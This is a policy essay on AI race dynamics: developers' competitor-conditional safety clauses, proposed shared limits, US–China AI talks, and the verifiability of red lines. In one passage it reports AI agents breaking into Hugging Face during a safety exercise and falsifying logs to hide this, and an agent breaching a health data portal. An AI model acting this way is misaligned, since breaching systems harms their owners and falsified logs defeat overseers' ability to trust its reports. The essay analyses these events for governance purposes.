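RAND researchers think preventive war is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that push states towards such a war and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and judges the probability low in absolute terms. This is expert judgement about a situation that has never occurred. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial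 general* adds that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure to attack but could also make leaders reluctant to take great risks.

The danger of war depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from the RAND work, since telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might itself make war more likely. Reassurance could have the same effect if it persuaded a rival that domination was possible. If the RAND estimate is right, Washington has good reason to take steps that give up little, such as regular diplomacy, because even a small chance of war between nuclear powers is serious. It has much less reason to put its chips under another country's control.

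The later RAND paper also found that a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The attacker would then be the leader, trying to stop others from catching up. Patell and Guest's promise would not clearly rule this out, because it covers only threats to a country's survival. The United States could bomb a rival's data centres and claim to have kept its word. The formal promises that Mazarr proposes would cover such an attack. He accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and would add cooperation on shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

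## The case for tying a developer's caution to what its rivals do

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, so some developers make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. They promise to hold back as long as their rivals do, but reserve the right to go ahead otherwise.

Supporters argue that one company's restraint does little good if others release equally dangerous models, and that a careful company that falls behind loses influence over the industry. A promise to hold back only if rivals do may also give those rivals a reason to be careful. With the payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, developer B gets 4 if it races while developer A holds back, 3 if both hold back, and 2 if both race. B therefore does best by racing if A always holds back, but by holding back if it believes A will race whenever it does.

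The promise also depends on how well A can tell what B is doing. Suppose A detects racing with probability *p* and mistakes restraint for racing with probability *f*. B can expect a payoff of 4 − 2*p* from racing and 3(1 − *f*) from holding back, so it prefers to hold back only if 2*p* − 3*f* is greater than 1. If A detects racing 80% of the time, B does better to hold back when A's false alarm rate is 10%, but to race when it is 25%.

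### The wording of the clauses

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to prevent that catastrophe.

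The second version widened this exception, and version 2.1 kept it in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contained a similar exception, which let OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the exception, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

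These exceptions can only make a developer less cautious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the footnote with an appendix of three commitments that mostly make the developer more cautious. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic first defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

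If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. Under the last commitment, "general upleveling", if a competitor has a significantly better individual safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

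| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | Must the developer announce the change? | Effect on caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Yes, by acknowledging the overall risk | Down |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Yes | Down |
| Anthropic, version 3: in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | No separate announcement | Up, until the lead ends |
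| Anthropic, version 3: careful competitors | All relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic | No separate announcement | Up, at least to their level |
| Anthropic, version 3: upleveling | One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Anthropic | No separate announcement | Up, not necessarily with a delay |

Anthropic must publish some of its reasoning about rivals in a Risk Report, which it releases every three to six months with some redactions. If it considers the danger from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that danger, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both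 approve the report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, kept the three commitments but changed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. The second test would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other obstacles kept the pace of progress constant. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

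Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under its framework of the same month, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A rival's release could therefore affect Meta's obligations even without a clause about rivals, because an ability that another model already provides is no longer unique.

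### What each developer could do after a reckless release

A rival might release a model that can help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, without any safeguards against this use.

OpenAI could weaken its own biological safeguards under its April 2025 framework if it met certain conditions. One was to remain more protective than the rival, which is easy if the rival's model has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk would therefore restrain OpenAI most, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. Anthropic could also lower its safeguards under version 2.1 of its policy, while pressing Washington to regulate.

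In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its current protections against the most immediate biological threat whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters on the model's use, controls on which trusted users are exempt from the filters, and security against theft. On this threat, the newer policy is therefore stricter than the one it replaced. Anthropic could still amend the policy, but its board would have to approve the change and the company would have to publish it by the date it took effect.

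If the rival's model can automate AI research, however, Anthropic can no longer claim to be alone in the lead, and its commitment to match careful competitors does not apply because this rival is reckless. The appendix then requires no delay, even if Anthropic cannot make a strong argument that its own model is safe. Anthropic would still have to pursue its own security and monitoring goals and explain its decision in a Risk Report. Since April 2026, it has also promised in the policy to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not committed to pausing in those cases.

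Arguments about added risk can also go out of date. Suppose the rival's release raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 5%, and another unguarded model would raise it to 5.5%. The second developer can reasonably call its contribution small. But if the rival fixes its model, the second developer's model becomes the main danger. The argument is stronger when the rival has released its model for anyone to download, because the rival cannot recall the copies.

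Several developers could also use the same argument in turn. Each would add only a little to the existing risk, and none would have a reason to restore its safeguards first.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the pledge. Anthropic instead committed to some measures regardless of what other developers did, and recommended more demanding ones for the whole industry.

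In the new policy, Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem, in which no company can secure what all of them need by acting alone. If a careful developer paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped the pledge without claiming that any particular rival had forced it to.

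The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, stressed how much work the existing safeguards had taken and said that some higher security standards were not yet possible. For example, Anthropic moved protection against theft by the most capable states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

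Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A company that publishes a report admitting its model is dangerous, but releases the model anyway, is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

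Williams and Freund later became more positive, partly because the policy introduced Risk Reports that also cover some models used only inside the company. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because it was honest. Anthropic also had other choices that would not have required it to stop while rivals went ahead. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending on safety, or required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability.

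They also point out that Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation, because a company that cannot safely hold back alone needs regulators to bind its competitors as well.

### Whether a promise that yields to competition is a red line

One objection to these clauses is that a limit is not a red line if a developer can drop it because of competition. Competition is the pressure most likely to make a developer cross the limit, so the promise fails when people most need it. Some of Anthropic's critics complained that the company had let its pause pledge seem more binding than it was.

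The objection applies to the old policy as well as the new one, because both allowed Anthropic to respond to careless rivals by being less careful. But the old policy required Anthropic to maintain strong safeguards unless it could justify an exception, while under the new one it adopts many of the stronger safeguards only if it has evidence that its competitors are careful or that it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies. The old policy favoured caution in those cases, while the new one leaves the decision largely to Anthropic's judgement.

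The condition that requires a leading company to delay may rarely be met. Since 2024, the median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, so it would be hard to find "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. A lead in automating AI research might last longer, but Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it believes it has lost the lead, so a competitor that kept gaining would shorten the delay.

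Evidence about careful competitors is also hard to obtain, because Anthropic needs it for all of them. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each of five careful competitors, and those chances were independent, it would have a 59% chance of getting it about all five. One secretive company could release Anthropic from this commitment, even if the other four had done everything Anthropic asked.

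It is also unclear what would count as strong evidence. Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were discussing audits of safety commitments before the science could support them. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Anthropic's policy calls for developers to make strong arguments that their systems are safe, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about which arguments are strong.

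Conditional promises still have some value despite these weaknesses. Under a conditional policy, a developer that can show its own safeguards work gives Anthropic a reason to match them, which it would not do under an unconditional policy. But the commitments in the appendix limit Anthropic only weakly, because Anthropic decides whether they apply and an outsider would struggle to prove it had decided wrongly.

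### Proposals for common limits

Shared standards could ease this difficulty by giving every developer the same test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it did not make the same commitment to a slower pace, which is harder for a company to maintain alone.

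OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that developers should compare their models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit based on this and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

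Unlike Anthropic's appendix, Pachocki's limit would require any developer that reached it to wait for safety research to advance, whether or not a competitor was close behind. Because the rule would apply to everyone, a careful developer would not lose its place by waiting. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki saw the limit as urgent because AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring and safety could keep up.

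He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Vanguard USA noted that neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing. OpenAI did take one step alone by publishing its internal measurements, which Pachocki said gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so at a real disadvantage to itself. Accepting that disadvantage makes OpenAI's interest in a shared measure more believable, but the disadvantage is the same whether or not OpenAI later accepts a limit.

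Amodei and OpenAI's leaders returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for shared standards. The first would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold of ability. To pass the initial threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could monitor its models. The second would limit how far superintelligence could exceed people, and this limit could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI system that fully shared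 human aims might escape human control if it became too advanced for people to understand.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage.

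The post also contained a promise that did not depend on rivals. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. But this promise is difficult to enforce without a test for when people would lose control, because OpenAI could keep building more capable systems and maintain that it had kept its promise.

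### Who would set and enforce the limits

Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an organisation that could write common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

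| Proposal | Who would set the rules | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | Lawmakers | Overseers acting under the law |
| Pachocki's common limits | Developers, by agreement | Developers, by keeping their commitments |
| Altman and Brockman's standards | Developers, with society deciding how far AI may exceed people | Left open |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body founded by three developers | Not set out in the September reports |

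The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its own industry, but most brokers must join it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The three AI companies reportedly plan to do without government oversight. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to support such a body didn't win enough backing within the Trump administration.

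A voluntary body could still help. Certified auditors might give Anthropic the strong evidence about competitors that its appendix requires, and common incident reports would make carelessness harder to hide. However, the standards described in September cover testing, reporting and auditing and would not limit how capable a model could become, so the companies would still need a separate agreement to adopt Pachocki's proposal. Such an agreement could raise antitrust questions, which have already limited what developers share about distillation.

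Legislation could bind developers that refused to join, including ones that had never promised restraint. Amodei's proposal therefore best matches Anthropic's account of why it could not pause alone. But American legislation would not by itself bind a company that trained and released its models in China. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes an earlier post in which Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Developers cannot give such a body authority over foreign competitors unless those competitors' governments agree.

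## The case for limits agreed between governments

Supporters of international limits argue that only a mutual limit is stable. A government that holds back alone takes on all the disadvantages of doing so and may get nothing in return. Under an agreement, it holds back in exchange for its rival's restraint, and it would lose that restraint if it cheated.

Under a mutual limit, states would also not have to rely on MAIM's threats or on a dominant state's promises. If neither side builds a system that could make it dominant, neither has to guess how the other would use one.

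### How quickly a rival must notice cheating

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, both states race if they choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every month, and that each values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's. While both hold back, each gets 3 a month. A state that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, then 2 a month.

If the rival takes *n* months to notice, cheating leaves a government no better off as long as 0.9ⁿ is at least one half, which is true for up to six months. More patient governments, counting next month's payoff at 95% of its value, could tolerate a delay of up to 13 months.

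An agreement can last between governments that distrust each other, provided each can catch the other cheating quickly enough to respond. If a few months of hidden work were enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the threat to start racing again would not deter cheating, because the response would come too late.

### The first talks, 2024

President Biden and President Xi approved talks on the dangers of AI after meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and disappointed the large American delegation. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese delegation quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

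Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally viewed any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought Chinese officials were less preoccupied with AGI than Americans were, so they found talk of losing control rather abstract. Their suspicion is understandable because Washington was already restricting China's supply of chips, and a limit proposed in the name of safety could have been another way to preserve the American lead.

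Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China was as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. If he is right, some of the indifference China showed in Geneva may have been a bargaining position, which would make it weak evidence of what limits Beijing might accept in return for something it wanted, such as looser export controls.

Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House described it more narrowly at the time, as affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, which could influence the person who decides.

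The understanding was easy to accept because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. It was almost impossible to check because neither government lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team did not seem particularly interested.

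### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The Trump administration returned to the idea shortly before the president's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after what officials described as shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. A senior official said the White House wanted to use the summit to start discussing an emergency channel, but had not decided how formal it should be. The two governments did not agree to set up a channel until September.

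The two governments held their first AI dialogue that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A few days later, during Xi's state visit, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round would take place in November.

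The White House published similar terms in a fact sheet, which used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

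Recent accidents suggest a use for the channel. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In an article cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if an American agent accidentally entered sensitive Chinese systems, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. He called a hotline a possible step in the right direction.

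A government can only warn of an incident it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to disclose an accident that its rival might misread, but much less reason to disclose an attack it ordered.

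In November, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could eventually help governments agree on a limit, because they would need common tests to measure what a model can do. But a government can share its testing methods without promising to hold back a model that does badly.

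### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in three different ways, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He first said humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved.

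These versions would forbid different things. A ship's defences might fire at an incoming missile without a person's approval. The first version would forbid this because it is a military decision, but it is hardly a major operation. A commander could also approve an operation and then let an AI system choose hundreds of targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American administration has not explained whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

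No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, VOA reported. China's public account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report in Rediff (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, Centrum.cz reported. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but the two governments will have no published text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

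Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult even if the agreement were clearly worded. An outside observer who saw a drone strike could not easily tell whether a person or a program had selected the target, and armed forces are unlikely to share the records that would show which it was.

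Trump described the outcome more broadly, saying that the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He did not want rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Without a list of the guardrails, it is unclear whether he meant anything beyond what Bessent had described.

### Whether the November session took place

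The officials' dialogue was also due to resume in November. According to 聯合新聞網, the two governments had confirmed a session for the 27th and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for November.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or published any result. They may have met privately or postponed it. The Taiwanese report said they had promised to meet by the end of the year, but both governments had publicly named November.

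Military talks between the United States and China were also moving slowly. In November the two armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after Xi's visit in September. Differing views within the American administration had delayed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year, which would give them another chance to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

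### What the two governments have limited

| Step | What it limits | Written down? | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing | No agreement to record | Not applicable |
| Peru understanding, November 2024 | A use: AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, in a published account of the meeting | No agreed method |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | No known limit | No known agreement on limits | Not applicable |
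| Washington agreement, September 2026 | Nothing, but the two sides would warn each other of incidents | Yes, in separate statements that leave "incident" undefined | Partly: a failure to warn could come out later |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | A use: AI acting alone in military decisions | Not in any published statement | No agreed method |

The United States and China have so far agreed on how they will use AI and on warning each other when something goes wrong, but not on a limit on how capable AI can become. Either government could keep every promise in the table while its developers trained the most powerful models they could. Bessent made the same point when he said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

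This probably made the promises easier to give. A government gives up little by agreeing not to let AI start a war if it already wants its generals to make that decision. A ceiling on capability would require both governments to give up something they want, and each would need much better evidence that the other was complying.

### The ceilings scientists have asked for

Scientists from China and the West have proposed stricter limits at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Chinese colleague Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

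- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Most of these red lines concern what a system can do, so they would limit its capabilities even if nobody intended to misuse it. Participants at a later meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that others could verify.

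The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some systems may already be close to the 2024 list's red line on cyberattacks. If governments adopted the list today, they might have to restrict existing models as well as stop developers from building stronger ones. Companies would probably resist losing products they already sell more than they would resist a limit on future models.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter signed by more than 200 prominent people, appeared in September 2025 as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with strong enforcement. The signatories left the choice of limits to governments, but the letter's organisers suggested examples, including bans on giving AI control over nuclear launches and on systems that can copy themselves without human control.

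As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement and are very unlikely to before the deadline. The Peru understanding partly covers the example about nuclear launches, but it predates the letter, involves only two countries and has no means of enforcement.

The US government also opposes the kind of international process the signatories want. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States has asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

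China is more open to a role for the UN, at least on military AI. It supported one in a joint statement with the Netherlands, described in El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But the statement covers how armed forces use AI, so even a treaty based on it might not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

### Whether a ceiling is possible

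Sceptics argue that governments cannot safely accept a limit they cannot verify. A country could announce that it had stopped and continue in secret, leaving its honest rival behind. The Los Angeles Times reported that some Americans suspect China's public focus on practical applications might hide an AGI programme. In the earlier example, a state could gain by cheating if its rival took seven months to notice, and nobody knows how long it would take to find a hidden training project.

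Supporters reply that adversaries need verification because they distrust each other, and that distrust has not always prevented agreements. In 1987, near the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The agreement is a useful precedent for cooperation between enemies, but less useful as a guide to inspections, because counting missiles is much easier than measuring an AI model's abilities.

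American sceptics also point to earlier deals with Beijing. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington came to believe that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and a later agreement on cybersecurity, had put American companies at a disadvantage. These sceptics think Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions that help it catch up.

An equal limit would affect the United States and China differently. If governments set a ceiling above the best current models, American developers would reach it first and have to wait while Chinese developers caught up. If they froze both countries at today's level, the United States would keep its lead, which is the kind of trap Sullivan thinks Beijing fears. Negotiators would have to compensate one side or the other, for example by relaxing export controls in return for a freeze.

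China may also see less reason to accept a limit. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that the Chinese believe there are "multiple races" and concentrate on using AI throughout their economy. A government that thinks only the Americans are racing towards AGI could reasonably question making concessions to stop them.

Bessent made a different argument against slowing down. He said that Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A mutual ceiling would partly address this concern, because it would also stop new Chinese models from becoming more dangerous. But it would not remove models that people have already downloaded or stop a third country from continuing development.

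Distrust was still evident in December. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said countries that abuse export controls were creating a "technological iron curtain". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he also told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

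Many supporters would start with that kind of dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit", and Sisson said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. A Chinese think tank has proposed sorting AI risks into levels, which might give the two sides a common vocabulary. In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Equal duties of this kind would burden both sides without requiring either to accept a ceiling.

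The size of the American lead may affect how far these talks can go. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more room to approve discussions, though Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A wider gap might therefore make both governments more willing to talk, but it would give the United States more to lose from accepting the same ceiling as China.

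## Whether a red line can be stated exactly and a crossing detected

A limit on AI, whether backed by a treaty or a threat, works only if the rival knows where the limit is and others can tell when the rival has crossed it. These are separate problems, since a government could state a clear limit that nobody can monitor, or watch a rival closely without saying what it would refuse to accept.

### Exact or vague

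If a red line is exact, a rival knows what to avoid, but also how far it can safely go. If a government promises to punish any training run above a certain size, the rival can train a model just below that size. A vague line may keep a cautious rival further back, but a bolder rival could cross it without realising.

Whether an exact or a vague red line works better depends partly on the penalty. Suppose a rival could raise its AI's abilities to 100 on some scale, and values each extra point at 1. One government announces a line at 80. Another reveals only that its line is somewhere between 60 and 100, and the rival considers every point in that range equally likely. Both governments detect and punish every crossing.

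| Penalty for crossing | Where the rival stops if the line is at 80 | Where it stops if the line is somewhere from 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 |
| 50 | 80 | 60 |

Under the vague line, each point above 60 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of punishment. If the penalty is 30, each point raises the expected penalty by 0.75, which is less than the point is worth to the rival, so it keeps going. If the penalty is 50, the increase is 1.25 per point, and the rival stops at 60. In this invented example, a vague line restrains a rival more than an exact line does when the penalty is heavy, but fails with a moderate penalty that would be enough to enforce an exact line. MAIM's critics doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a project. If they are right, an exact line would suit MAIM better.

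American policy on Taiwan is ambiguous about how the United States would respond, but a large-scale Chinese attack is a fairly clear trigger. AI development has no equally clear trigger. A government that was vague about both the trigger and its response would tell its rival little about what to avoid or what to expect.

MIRI researchers took the opposite approach in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would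 need neither.

The draft also explicitly allows the coalition to use sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, to disrupt a country's development of superintelligence. The full text includes an article headed "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country to be effective. An explicit power to intervene would also warn countries outside the treaty of what they risked.

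The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, so the treaty would stop developers from training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. The wide margin below the level thought dangerous reduces the danger from a rival that stops just short of the limit. But governments would also have to forbid work they considered harmless, which makes the treaty harder to win support for.

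A government could also write an exact policy and keep the details secret. For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from government, industry and civil society. Their top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The paper recommends a detailed internal policy and a less specific public one.

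Officials who keep a red line secret could agree on their response before a crisis without telling attackers which thefts would go unpunished. But a rival cannot deliberately avoid crossing a line it does not know about. Secrecy therefore suits a red line against theft, which governments already know the victim will resent, better than a limit on a rival's own research, which the rival may consider legitimate.

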